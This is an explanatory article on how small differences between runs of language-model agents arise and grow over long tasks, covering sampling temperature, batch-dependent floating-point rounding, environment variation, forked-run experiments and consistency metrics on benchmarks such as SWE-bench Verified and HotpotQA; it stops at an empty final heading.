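# How small differences between runs of a language model agent grow over long tasks

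## Agents, trajectories and why identical runs differ

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model issues an action, usually a call to a software tool. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result before issuing the next one. Agents repair software, handle customer requests and search the web. An agent that attempts the same task twice often takes different actions, receives different replies and reaches a different outcome, and sometimes one attempt succeeds where the other fails. The first difference can be a single word. People who want to give agents long tasks have reason to ask whether such differences grow as tasks get longer, and whether long tasks fail more often than the error rate of a single step would predict.

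### The agent loop

The program around the model is the scaffold (many authors write "harness"). The environment is everything the agent acts on and reads from, such as files, databases, web pages or a user. One complete attempt at a task is a run. Within a run the same cycle repeats, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is the text the model will read: instructions, the task, a list of tools and the record of what has happened so far.
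2. The model generates its output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output typically contains some reasoning and then a tool call.
3. The scaffold parses the output and executes the call.
4. The environment returns a reply, perhaps the contents of a file or an error message.
5. The scaffold appends the output and the reply to the context and starts again, until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit.

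One action together with its reply makes a step, and the ordered record of all the steps is the trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as an alternating sequence:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening prompt, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is the environment's reply, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. The context for the next step is everything so far: C_{k+1} = C_k ⊕ G_k ⊕ R_k. (Some production scaffolds shorten or summarise old context, and the formula does not cover those.) So each output depends on every earlier output and reply. Each reply depends on the action and on the state of the environment at that moment, most of which the agent never sees.

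### Sampling

The commonest source of a first difference is deliberate. At every token the model computes a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support agent with four candidate tokens and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and refuses with 0.019. Two independent runs would therefore choose differently at this token about 53% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities). At T = 0.5 that falls to about 24%.

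Most tokens are far more predictable than this one, but a run contains many of them. If two runs agree at each token with probability 0.99, the chance that they are still identical is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100 tokens and below 1% after 500. Sampled runs will therefore almost certainly diverge in any task of realistic length. The coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

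### Temperature 0 and deterministic inference

Most servers return varying text for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores depend on an enormous number of such sums.

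Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes differences between identical runs to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, the number of requests varies with the load, and the routines on the graphics processor (GPU) split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The paper rejects the popular explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time. The usual computation of a model's scores contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives the same bits every time. When the company requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, it got 80 distinct texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens,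 after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Rounding can change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that such near-ties are common in models that write out long reasoning. With BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, over 90% of one small reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere across the combinations, compared with 2.2% with the 32-bit format FP32. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each answer is worth 3.3 points on such a short test, which inflates the BF16 figure but doesn't explain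 why accuracy did not vary in FP32.

The remedy is to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch. With such batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions were identical. Later the same month LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), added the method to SGLang, an open-source serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also gave each request its own random seed, so that sampling above temperature 0 repeats exactly too. The slowdown has largely confined the technique to debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that one request needing determinism cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. By November 2026 most of the slowdown had gone. The system in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic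 modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. Under SGLang's ordinary, non-deterministic settings, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Agents are a harder case than single questions because every step sends the whole history again, and the server may reuse its earlier computations for that history or redo them with different rounding. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition strict enough to cover this. Two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state must produce bit-identical scores at every output position that both reach, however the server handles batches and stored results. Under this definition, three of the four configurations tested using the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang matched throughout with Llama3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category of test with Gemma3-4B. The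 paper's own engine, which rests on machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A mismatch in the last bits of a score need not change any token, so these failures overstate what a user would notice.

Most users cannot access any of these settings, because they call the model through a company's interface. They may also be sending different inputs without knowing it, since many system prompts include the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the model returned identical outputs when the date was held fixed, but that a different date could change the results of an evaluation. A deterministic system repeats its path when nothing has changed, but a trivial change in the input can still make it take a different path.

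### The environment as a source

Two runs can also diverge because the environment responds differently. Web pages change between runs, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists further variation that websites introduce on purpose, including A/B tests, personalisation and rate limits. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) calls exact reproduction impossible on the open internet, even with every model at temperature 0. Users are also part of the environment. In many tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer, and its replies vary for all the reasons given above. To isolate the variation that comes from the agent's model, researchers have to keep the environment fixed, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did with ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

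Machine resources are easier to overlook. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, limits the time, memory and processors available for each task. Time spent waiting for a slow model server counts towards the limit, so an agent can take the same actions in two runs but finish in one and run out of time in the other. An audit in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In 43% of those 28, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. In 29%, the resource limits were too tight or the environment had some other fault. Even after repairs, more than half of all failed attempts involved a timeout. A longer time limit closed a gap of 20 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, GPT 5.4.

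Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that lifting the memory and time limits raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved per attempt by roughly 5–10%. Buchanan and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which infrastructure settings alone shifted agents' coding scores. All of these results compare one configuration with another. They establish that the limits decide many outcomes, but none of them isolates how much outcomes vary under the same limits between a busy hour and a quiet one.

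### Divergence, error and outcome variance

People who call agents "unreliable" often conflate divergence, errors and outcome variance. Two runs diverge when their trajectories differ. An error is a single step that is wrong for the task, such as an edit to the wrong file. Outcome variance measures how much success and failure vary across runs of the same task. If the agent solves the task with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when every run succeeds or every run fails and largest at p = ½.

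Runs often diverge without a mistake or a failure. Suppose that in one run the agent searches a code base for the name of a faulty function, while in another it executes the failing test and follows the error message to the same line. It writes the same correct patch both times. The trajectories have little in common after the first few words, yet neither contains a mistake and both runs pass.

An agent can make errors even when its runs don't differ. Suppose an agent runs on a deterministic server, working against a frozen copy of a booking database, and reads 03/04 as the third of April where the company means the fourth of March. Every run is identical and books the wrong day. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that consistency is independent of correctness, since an agent can fail in the same way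 each time. This agent's score on a pure consistency measure would be perfect, but its pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, would be zero.

An error also does not have to end in failure. Gupta and colleagues measure how much of a known correct fix is missing from the code after each edit, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). They describe a run that moves away from the fix partway through, then returns and solves the task. Because their scale compares text, moving away from the fix does not prove that the agent made a mistake, but an agent that made a bad edit and then undid it would produce this pattern.

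Outcomes can vary without divergence or error in the agent's runs, but only if something outside the agent causes the difference. One possible cause is the program that grades the finished work, which also runs on a machine with limited resources. Buchanan and colleagues found Terminal-Bench tasks in which the grading program or even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit. Two runs could therefore match token for token, contain no wrong step, and still receive different verdicts because the grader ran out of memory while grading one of them.

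Often all three occur together. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs shared their first 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and searched a single file, while the second continued with "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first run found the right file but later inserted new code in the wrong place and failed. The second succeeded. They interpret this as a small difference growing into opposite outcomes, which is plausible, but a single pair of runs cannot show whether the misplaced insertion followed from the narrower search or would have happened about as often after either opening.

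## How environment feedback amplifies or absorbs a difference

The two Django runs parted over a single word and finished with opposite results. A difference that small has to get through several stages before it can affect an outcome, and it can disappear at most of them:

1. One token changes. The model reads its own output as it writes, so the probabilities of all later tokens change as well.
2. The tool call changes, for example to a different search term.
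3. The environment returns a different reply.
4. The scaffold adds the call and the reply to the context, and the model reads both at every later step.
5. Some calls also alter the environment, for instance by editing a file. From then on the same command can return different replies in the two runs.

A difference that begins in the environment, such as a changed web page, enters at the third stage.

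An early difference can reach later steps through the context, the environment, or both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the history that the agent sees, the state of the environment, and the state of the running processes, such as the position of a random-number generator. Two runs can have identical files but different histories, or different files but identical histories.

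### The Django runs in detail

Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the task was to let programmers loop over those pages directly. In both runs, the agent restated the request and reasoned that it first had to find the class. At token 94, it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. Either phrase could have introduced the same command, but the agent searched only `django/core/paginator.py` in the first run and all of `django/core/` in the second.

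The first run searched more narrowly, but it had guessed the path correctly. Bjarnason and colleagues credit the second run's broader search with a more careful analysis of the code, which led that run to the right place for the new method. The first run inserted the method in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. Feedback could still have helped the first run recover, because Python cannot load a file with such an error, so almost any test of the class would have exposed the mistake.

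The pair comes from a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with automated tests that check each fix. The study tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents) and the larger Devstral-2. Each ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Running every task ten times at each of two temperature settings produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

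For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0, counting from the end of the shared prompt. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, so even at temperature 0 most pairs probably diverged while the model was still writing its first piece of reasoning, before the environment had returned anything. Runs stayed identical for longer at temperature 0, but their scores varied at least as much as at the higher temperatures. The point where two runs first differ is little help in predicting whether the difference will matter.

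### What makes a difference disappear or grow

The environment absorbs a difference when both runs still end up with the same information or the same external state. In the simplest case, the runs word something differently but make the same tool call and get the same reply. Different calls can also lead to the same discovery, as in the earlier example of the faulty function.

Tests can absorb a difference between two runs. Suppose the agent edits a file correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. The tests fail in the second run, and the agent reads the error message, undoes its edit and makes the correct one. The two repositories are now identical, although the second run took longer.

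Search results can amplify a small difference between two runs. If the agent in one run opens a plausible but irrelevant file, it may form a wrong theory of the bug and base its next searches on it. The two runs then collect different evidence, and the misled agent may never open the file that would correct its theory.

Actions that change the environment amplify a difference between runs when later steps build on them or when nobody can undo them. An agent can restore an edited file, but it cannot recall an email or a payment in the same way. Even reversible changes can do harm if they stay in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in one repository. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. The comparison measures the effect of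 inherited damage, which is only one way the environments of two runs can differ.

The environment can absorb a difference between two runs, but a scaffold that only appends text keeps that difference in the context for the rest of the task, so the two contexts can never become identical again. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, makes the same observation about text generation in general, where the state is the whole context, which keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value. Two runs can therefore "rejoin" only in the sense of having the same plan or the same external state. The old difference is still in the context and could change a later choice.

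Scaffolds that discard old text can remove the difference altogether. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested the effect of memory in 30-step loops in which gpt-4o-mini kept continuing its own text, without tools. Partway through, the experimenter inserted foreign text and checked whether the loop moved to a different cluster of similar texts and was still outside its original cluster at the end. With 400 inserted tokens, this happened in about 36% of loops that kept only the latest 12,000 characters and in about half of those that kept everything. With 1,500 tokens, it happened in 75–80% of the loops that kept everything. Pairs of loops without any insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so some of this movement may be ordinary drift. Moving to a different cluster also need not affect whether a task succeeds.

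The instruction repeated in the loop also matters. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated paraphrasing drew texts closer together, while repeated negation with the same model kept them drifting. A model therefore has no single rate of divergence, because the rate also depends on the task, the scaffold and the environment.

### An illustration with two states

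A toy model shows how much the chance of rejoining matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Call two runs matched if they have the same plan and the same external state, whatever their wording. At each step, matched runs split with probability s and split runs rejoin with probability m. If p_n is the share of pairs that are matched after n steps, then

p_{n+1} = (1 − s) p_n + m (1 − p_n)

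If every pair starts out matched, the solution is

p_n = m/(s + m) + [s/(s + m)] (1 − s − m)ⁿ

If matched runs split with probability s = 0.05 at each step and never rejoin (m = 0), the share of pairs still matched after n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% after 20 steps. If split runs rejoin with probability m = 0.2 at each step, a split lasts five steps on average, and the matched share settles at 0.2/(0.05 + 0.2), or 80%, and doesn't fall further on longer tasks.

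Irreversible actions spoil this stability. Suppose that at each step 1% of the split pairs separate for good, perhaps because one run has sent an email that the other has not. The matched share then develops as follows:

| Steps | No rejoining (m = 0) | Rejoining (m = 0.2) | Rejoining, with 1% of splits becoming permanent at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 78% |
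| 200 | under 0.01% | 80% | 55% |

In a short task the permanent splits are barely visible, but over 200 steps they separate a large share of the pairs.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. It keeps m constant, whereas real runs probably become less likely to rejoin the longer they have been apart, because each context fills up with evidence for its own plan. It also ignores whether runs succeed or fail, although two runs that split may both solve the task. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of m for an agent that uses tools.

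### Whether "butterfly effect" is the right name

Bjarnason and colleagues describe the spread of an early token difference as a "butterfly effect". The phrase comes from chaos theory, which has a precise measure for it. Take two copies of a deterministic system that start a tiny distance ‖δ(0)‖ apart. If the distance between them changes on average as

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖ e^{λt}

then λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. Small differences die out if λ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive. A system is usually called chaotic if λ is positive, its motion stays within bounds and it never settles into a repeating cycle.

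Exponential growth limits how far ahead we can predict. With λ = 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth reaches size 1 after about 138 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would add only another 69 steps. This is why weather forecasts have a limited horizon.

To call an agent chaotic in this sense, researchers would have to measure λ for the whole loop of model, scaffold and environment. That requires at least the following:

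- **Identical randomness in both runs.** Two agents that sample independently will take different paths even if every difference between them dies out quickly, just as two people tossing coins get different sequences. The experiment therefore needs deterministic inference or the same random draws in both runs, and an environment that always responds to the same actions in the same way.
- **A distance between states.** The state includes the context, the files and the running processes. It is far from obvious how to combine a rephrased sentence and a deleted table into one number.
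- **Very small initial differences.** The smallest visible change to a text is one token, which is already large. Smaller changes exist only in the numbers inside the model, before it selects a token.
- **Enough steps before the distance stops growing.** λ describes the early growth of a difference. Once two runs are pursuing unrelated plans, the distance between them has little room left to increase.

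No one appears to have measured this for an agent with tools. In a review of about 200 papers, Farid lists the exponent as unmeasured even for ordinary text generation. He also describes it as an open question whether feedback from tools destabilises agent loops, as delayed feedback can destabilise mechanical systems.

The closest attempt, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), used a small reasoning model without tools. The researchers made tiny changes to the numerical representation of a prompt, ran the model at temperature 0 and tracked the distance between its internal states in pairs of runs. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between them sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed and the distance jumped. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, and the researchers concluded that discrete tokens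 prevent a robust estimate of λ. They still see hallmarks of chaos in the results, including strong sensitivity to the starting point.

The same experiment also showed a difference being absorbed. When Jaca and colleagues limited the model's context to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, the runs never diverged. The altered prompt left the window while both runs were still producing the same tokens, so both runs then had the same input. With a larger window, the prompt stayed in context and the runs diverged after a delay.

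λ is easier to define in a loop without discrete tokens. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) analyses a loop that feeds a continuous quantity back into the model. The loop can be chaotic, but above a certain temperature it settles into the same state from every starting point. An agent's tool calls consist of discrete tokens, so neither result applies directly to agents.

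*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that tiny perturbations could change the decisions of committees of language models, and that deterministic execution alone did not remove the instability. The paper explicitly does not claim to have proved deterministic chaos. The same caution seems right for agents, because experiments have shown that tiny changes can alter what an agent does, but not that differences between runs grow exponentially. The jumps that Jaca and colleagues observed look more like the toy model's sudden splits than like smooth growth.

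### Forking and replaying runs

A more practical experiment is to fork a run. The experimenter stops it at some step, then repeatedly restores the files and history from that step and lets the agent continue. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this at many points along 47 failed runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. They define the value of a history h_t as

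V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with its remaining budget of steps

The drop in success probability at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). In a failed run, the drops add up to the agent's initial success probability, so each step accounts for a share of the loss. Each run required 331 continuations on average.

In 17 of the 47 failures, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. About 81% of the largest drops occurred on steps that only read something, although such steps made up 75% of all steps, and 6% occurred on edits. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a `find` command at step 6 turned the agent towards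 the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

This is the best available evidence that a search result can change the course of a whole run. Reading doesn't change the files, so the damage must have come through the context. But the agent's chance of success in the Matplotlib run was already low, at 28%, and the method is imprecise about single steps. When the researchers simulated repetitions of their procedure, it picked the same decisive step only 28% of the time. The pattern of early losses is therefore more reliable than any individual example. The same procedure could settle the Django case by forking both runs just after their first searches and testing whether the narrower search lowered the chance of success.

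Shen and colleagues chose to study tasks that the agent solved in some runs and failed in others, which were a minority of their sample. The agent solved 77 of the 150 sampled tasks in all eight initial runs and 28 in none, so differences between those runs did not change the result for 70% of the tasks. Some of these tasks were presumably so easy or so hard that almost any path would have led to the same result.

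Forks, in which a model continues from a rebuilt point in an earlier run, can also show where divergence comes from. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) rebuilt coding runs in fresh containers by repeating their recorded commands, then let the same model continue at temperature 0. The exit codes of the repeated commands, which report only success or failure, matched the originals in 99.99% of 11,702 cases. Even so, about half of the Qwen3-14B forks took a different action from the original run at some point, compared with 90–96% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The two models also ran in different compressed number formats, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the serving setup.

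Gonuguntla reasonably concludes that errors in rebuilding the environment are an unlikely cause of these differences. However, a command can return the same exit code twice and print different text. Shen and colleagues also compared the printed text, after masking predictable variations such as timestamps, and could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs. The remaining runs contained other values that changed from one execution to the next. Most such changes are probably harmless, but they reach the model, and a check of exit codes would not detect them.

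None of Gonuguntla's 359 same-model forks changed a failure into a success or the reverse. This is weak evidence of absorption, because the models solved only 0–3% of the tasks to begin with and nearly every fork was going to fail anyway.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a scripted agent that followed a known correct solution while the simulated tools failed at random. They saved 24 intermediate states and restored each one several times. With no control over the random numbers, copies restored from the same state differed in 17 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 22 when 20% did. The environment alone caused these differences, but the final grade never changed because the script retried failed calls. A real model might instead change its plan after a failed call, which the experiment could not test.

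The same study showed that restoring a run incompletely can introduce differences that a researcher could wrongly attribute to the agent. When each restored copy started with the same random seed, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. They still differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one, because the saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. *When, Which, and What to Fork* (2026) describes a cruder version of this problem, in which an experimenter restores the transcript but not the agent's edits to the repository, so the history describes work that the files do not contain.

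A direct way to measure the environment's share of the difference between two diverged runs would be to continue one run's history with the other run's files. Many such combinations make no sense, because the history would include edits that are missing from the files. It is easier to keep the files fixed and change only the text. *TraceGraph* (2026) saves the workspace and conversation of a struggling agent, then continues the run with and without an added note about what seems to be going wrong. This tests the influence of the context in one particular state, but it does not show how much of the difference between two ordinary runs came through the context and how much through the files.

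Few experiments restore a working state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored such a state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three. None of the published intervention methods they review reports measuring how often its restored states reproduce the original run. No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the difference between ordinary runs comes from the model's own variation and how much comes from the environment's replies.

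## What repeated runs of the same agent show

Running the same task several times from the start and comparing the records is much easier than forking a run, which requires control over the files, the history and the random numbers. The comparison can show how often runs differ, in what respect, and whether agents whose runs differ more also fail more, but it cannot show what caused a difference.

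### Ways to measure consistency

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* rely mainly on five measures between them:

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct action sequences | Number of different sequences among N runs | How different they are: one extra step counts as much as a new approach |
| Answer agreement | Share of runs that give the most common answer | How the runs got there, and whether the answer is right |
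| First divergent step | Earliest step at which runs act differently | Everything afterwards, including whether the runs rejoin |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 1 minus the normalised edit distance between two lists of tool names | What the agent asked each tool to do |
| Argument consistency | Overlap of argument names and values at the same step number | Whether two different values mean the same thing |

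The edit distance d between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For two runs with tool sequences s and s′,

tool-sequence similarity = 1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

If f and f′ are the sets of argument names and values that the two runs use at a given step,

argument consistency = |f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

The reported scores are averages over all pairs of runs and, for arguments, over all steps that both runs reach.

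Suppose an agent fixes a bug in five steps, and in a second run it does exactly the same but lists the files first:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | search | open | edit | test | submit | |
| Run B | search | list | open | edit | test | submit |

Compared step by step, the runs agree at only one of the five steps that both reach, or 20%. Inserting one call into A's sequence produces B's, so their tool-sequence similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Argument consistency compares A's "open" with B's "list", A's "edit" with B's "open", and so on, so it falls to about 20% even if the five shared calls have identical arguments. The runs produce two distinct sequences, the most possible for two runs.

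*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the actions that runs take in the same situation, whatever the step number. It merges matching states from ten runs into one graph. A state includes both the environment and what the agent has already found out. The agreement at a state is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there.

They then tested how well each measure predicts whether an agent solves a task in at least half of its runs. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved task scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across three models (Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini) and three benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the graph score, 0.73 for argument consistency, 0.67 for tool-sequence similarity and 0.63 for the number of distinct sequences. On AppWorld, where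 runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, the number of distinct sequences predicted success about as well as chance (0.48 to 0.53), presumably because nearly every run had a unique sequence.

Part of the graph score's lead may come from run length. The score divides by the total number of actions but counts each run only once per state, so an agent that keeps returning to the same states scores badly even if all ten runs repeat the same loop. In the household benchmark ALFWorld, failed tasks took two to three times as many steps as solved ones.

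Another approach is to have a second model read two transcripts and decide whether they reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tried this with five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. The AUROC for using this consistency to separate solved tasks from failed ones was 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but 0.34 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where failed tasks tended to look more consistent than solved ones. The agent solved only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another.

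### Consistent runs and correct answers

Mehta's first study used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one text. The agent had tools to search for documents, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Each of four models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Over ten runs of the same question, the models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences, depending on the model.

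Accuracy was much higher on questions with at most two distinct sequences than on questions with four or more. The last three columns below give the same gap within groups of similar difficulty, in percentage points:

| Model | Distinct sequences | Accuracy, two or fewer | Accuracy, four or more | Gap | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 |
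| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 |

Difficulty explains much of the gap. Hard questions make an agent both less accurate and less consistent, so accuracy and consistency go together even if neither causes the other. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was still substantial for Gemini (−0.49), but weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and absent for Claude (0.01).

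The control for difficulty is imperfect. Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under study, so the control may remove part of any real link. The comparisons within the medium and hard groups also rest on only 6 to 24 questions on each side.

The negative gaps on hard questions come partly from the grading. For example, the automatic check marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient comparison, all four models had gaps of +9 to +16 points on hard questions.

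Questions with longer runs also produced a larger number of distinct sequences, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. Some of this is because every extra step is another chance for two runs to differ. Difficulty probably contributes too, since an agent that is struggling searches more. But agents with longer runs are not always less regular. When Mehta ran the same models on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude took 53 steps on average and GPT-5 only 10.5, but the standard deviation of the step count was 18% of the mean for Claude and 30% for GPT-5.

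Lowering the temperature reduced the variety of actions without improving the answers. On 20 of the HotpotQA questions, Llama's average number of distinct action sequences in five runs fell from 3.3 at temperature 0.7 to 2.3 at temperature 0, and Claude's fell from 1.7 to 1.0. Accuracy was the same at both temperatures, 82% for Llama and 85% for Claude. A sample of 20 questions is too small to rule out a small effect on accuracy, but much of the variation evidently did not affect the result.

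Sampling settings can also distort comparisons between models. At temperature 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs, and it became variable only after Mehta changed another sampling setting. A ranking of models by consistency therefore partly reflects how their providers sample.

### Tools, arguments and the order of actions

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* covers office-style tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs, using the deterministic tools mentioned earlier.

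Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but filled in different search terms, date formats or message texts. The real contrast is probably smaller than the gap between these scores, because one extra call lowers argument consistency far more than tool-sequence similarity, as in the five-step example.

Where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% below that. Argument consistency had no detectable link with correctness (r = 0.12, against 0.32 for tool-sequence similarity). The paper concludes that argument differences are harmless, which seems too strong as a general rule because it had at most 114 combinations of model and task, too few to rule out a modest correlation.

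Many of the differences were also trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitalization. A different payment amount or travel date would matter. The result suggests only that most argument differences in these tasks were rewordings.

Vague instructions made runs less alike. On deliberately underspecified requests, argument consistency averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 on other tasks, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. If agents also got the vague tasks wrong more often, that would explain part of the link between similar tool sequences and correct results.

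Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared the order of an agent's actions with their overall mix. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service problems from τ-bench. For each pair of runs they calculated

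distributional consistency = 1 − JSD(p, p′)

sequence consistency = 1 − d(a, a′) / max(|a|, |a′|)

Here p is the share of each type of action in a run, and a is the ordered list of actions. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs have identical shares and 1 when they have no types of action in common.

Distributional consistency was substantially higher than sequence consistency. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern: agents reliably choose similar kinds of action but vary the order. However, by definition, the sequence score can never be higher than the distributional score, so only the size of the gap is informative. Reordering actions lowers only the sequence score. For example, the runs "search, open" and "open, search" have a distributional consistency of 1 and a sequence consistency of 0. Changing the mix of actions lowers the sequence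 score at least as much as the distributional score.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task. If so, less consistent behaviour in a stronger model is not necessarily a defect. Some of the variation on GAIA may also come from the web pages the agents visited.

### Early splits and final results

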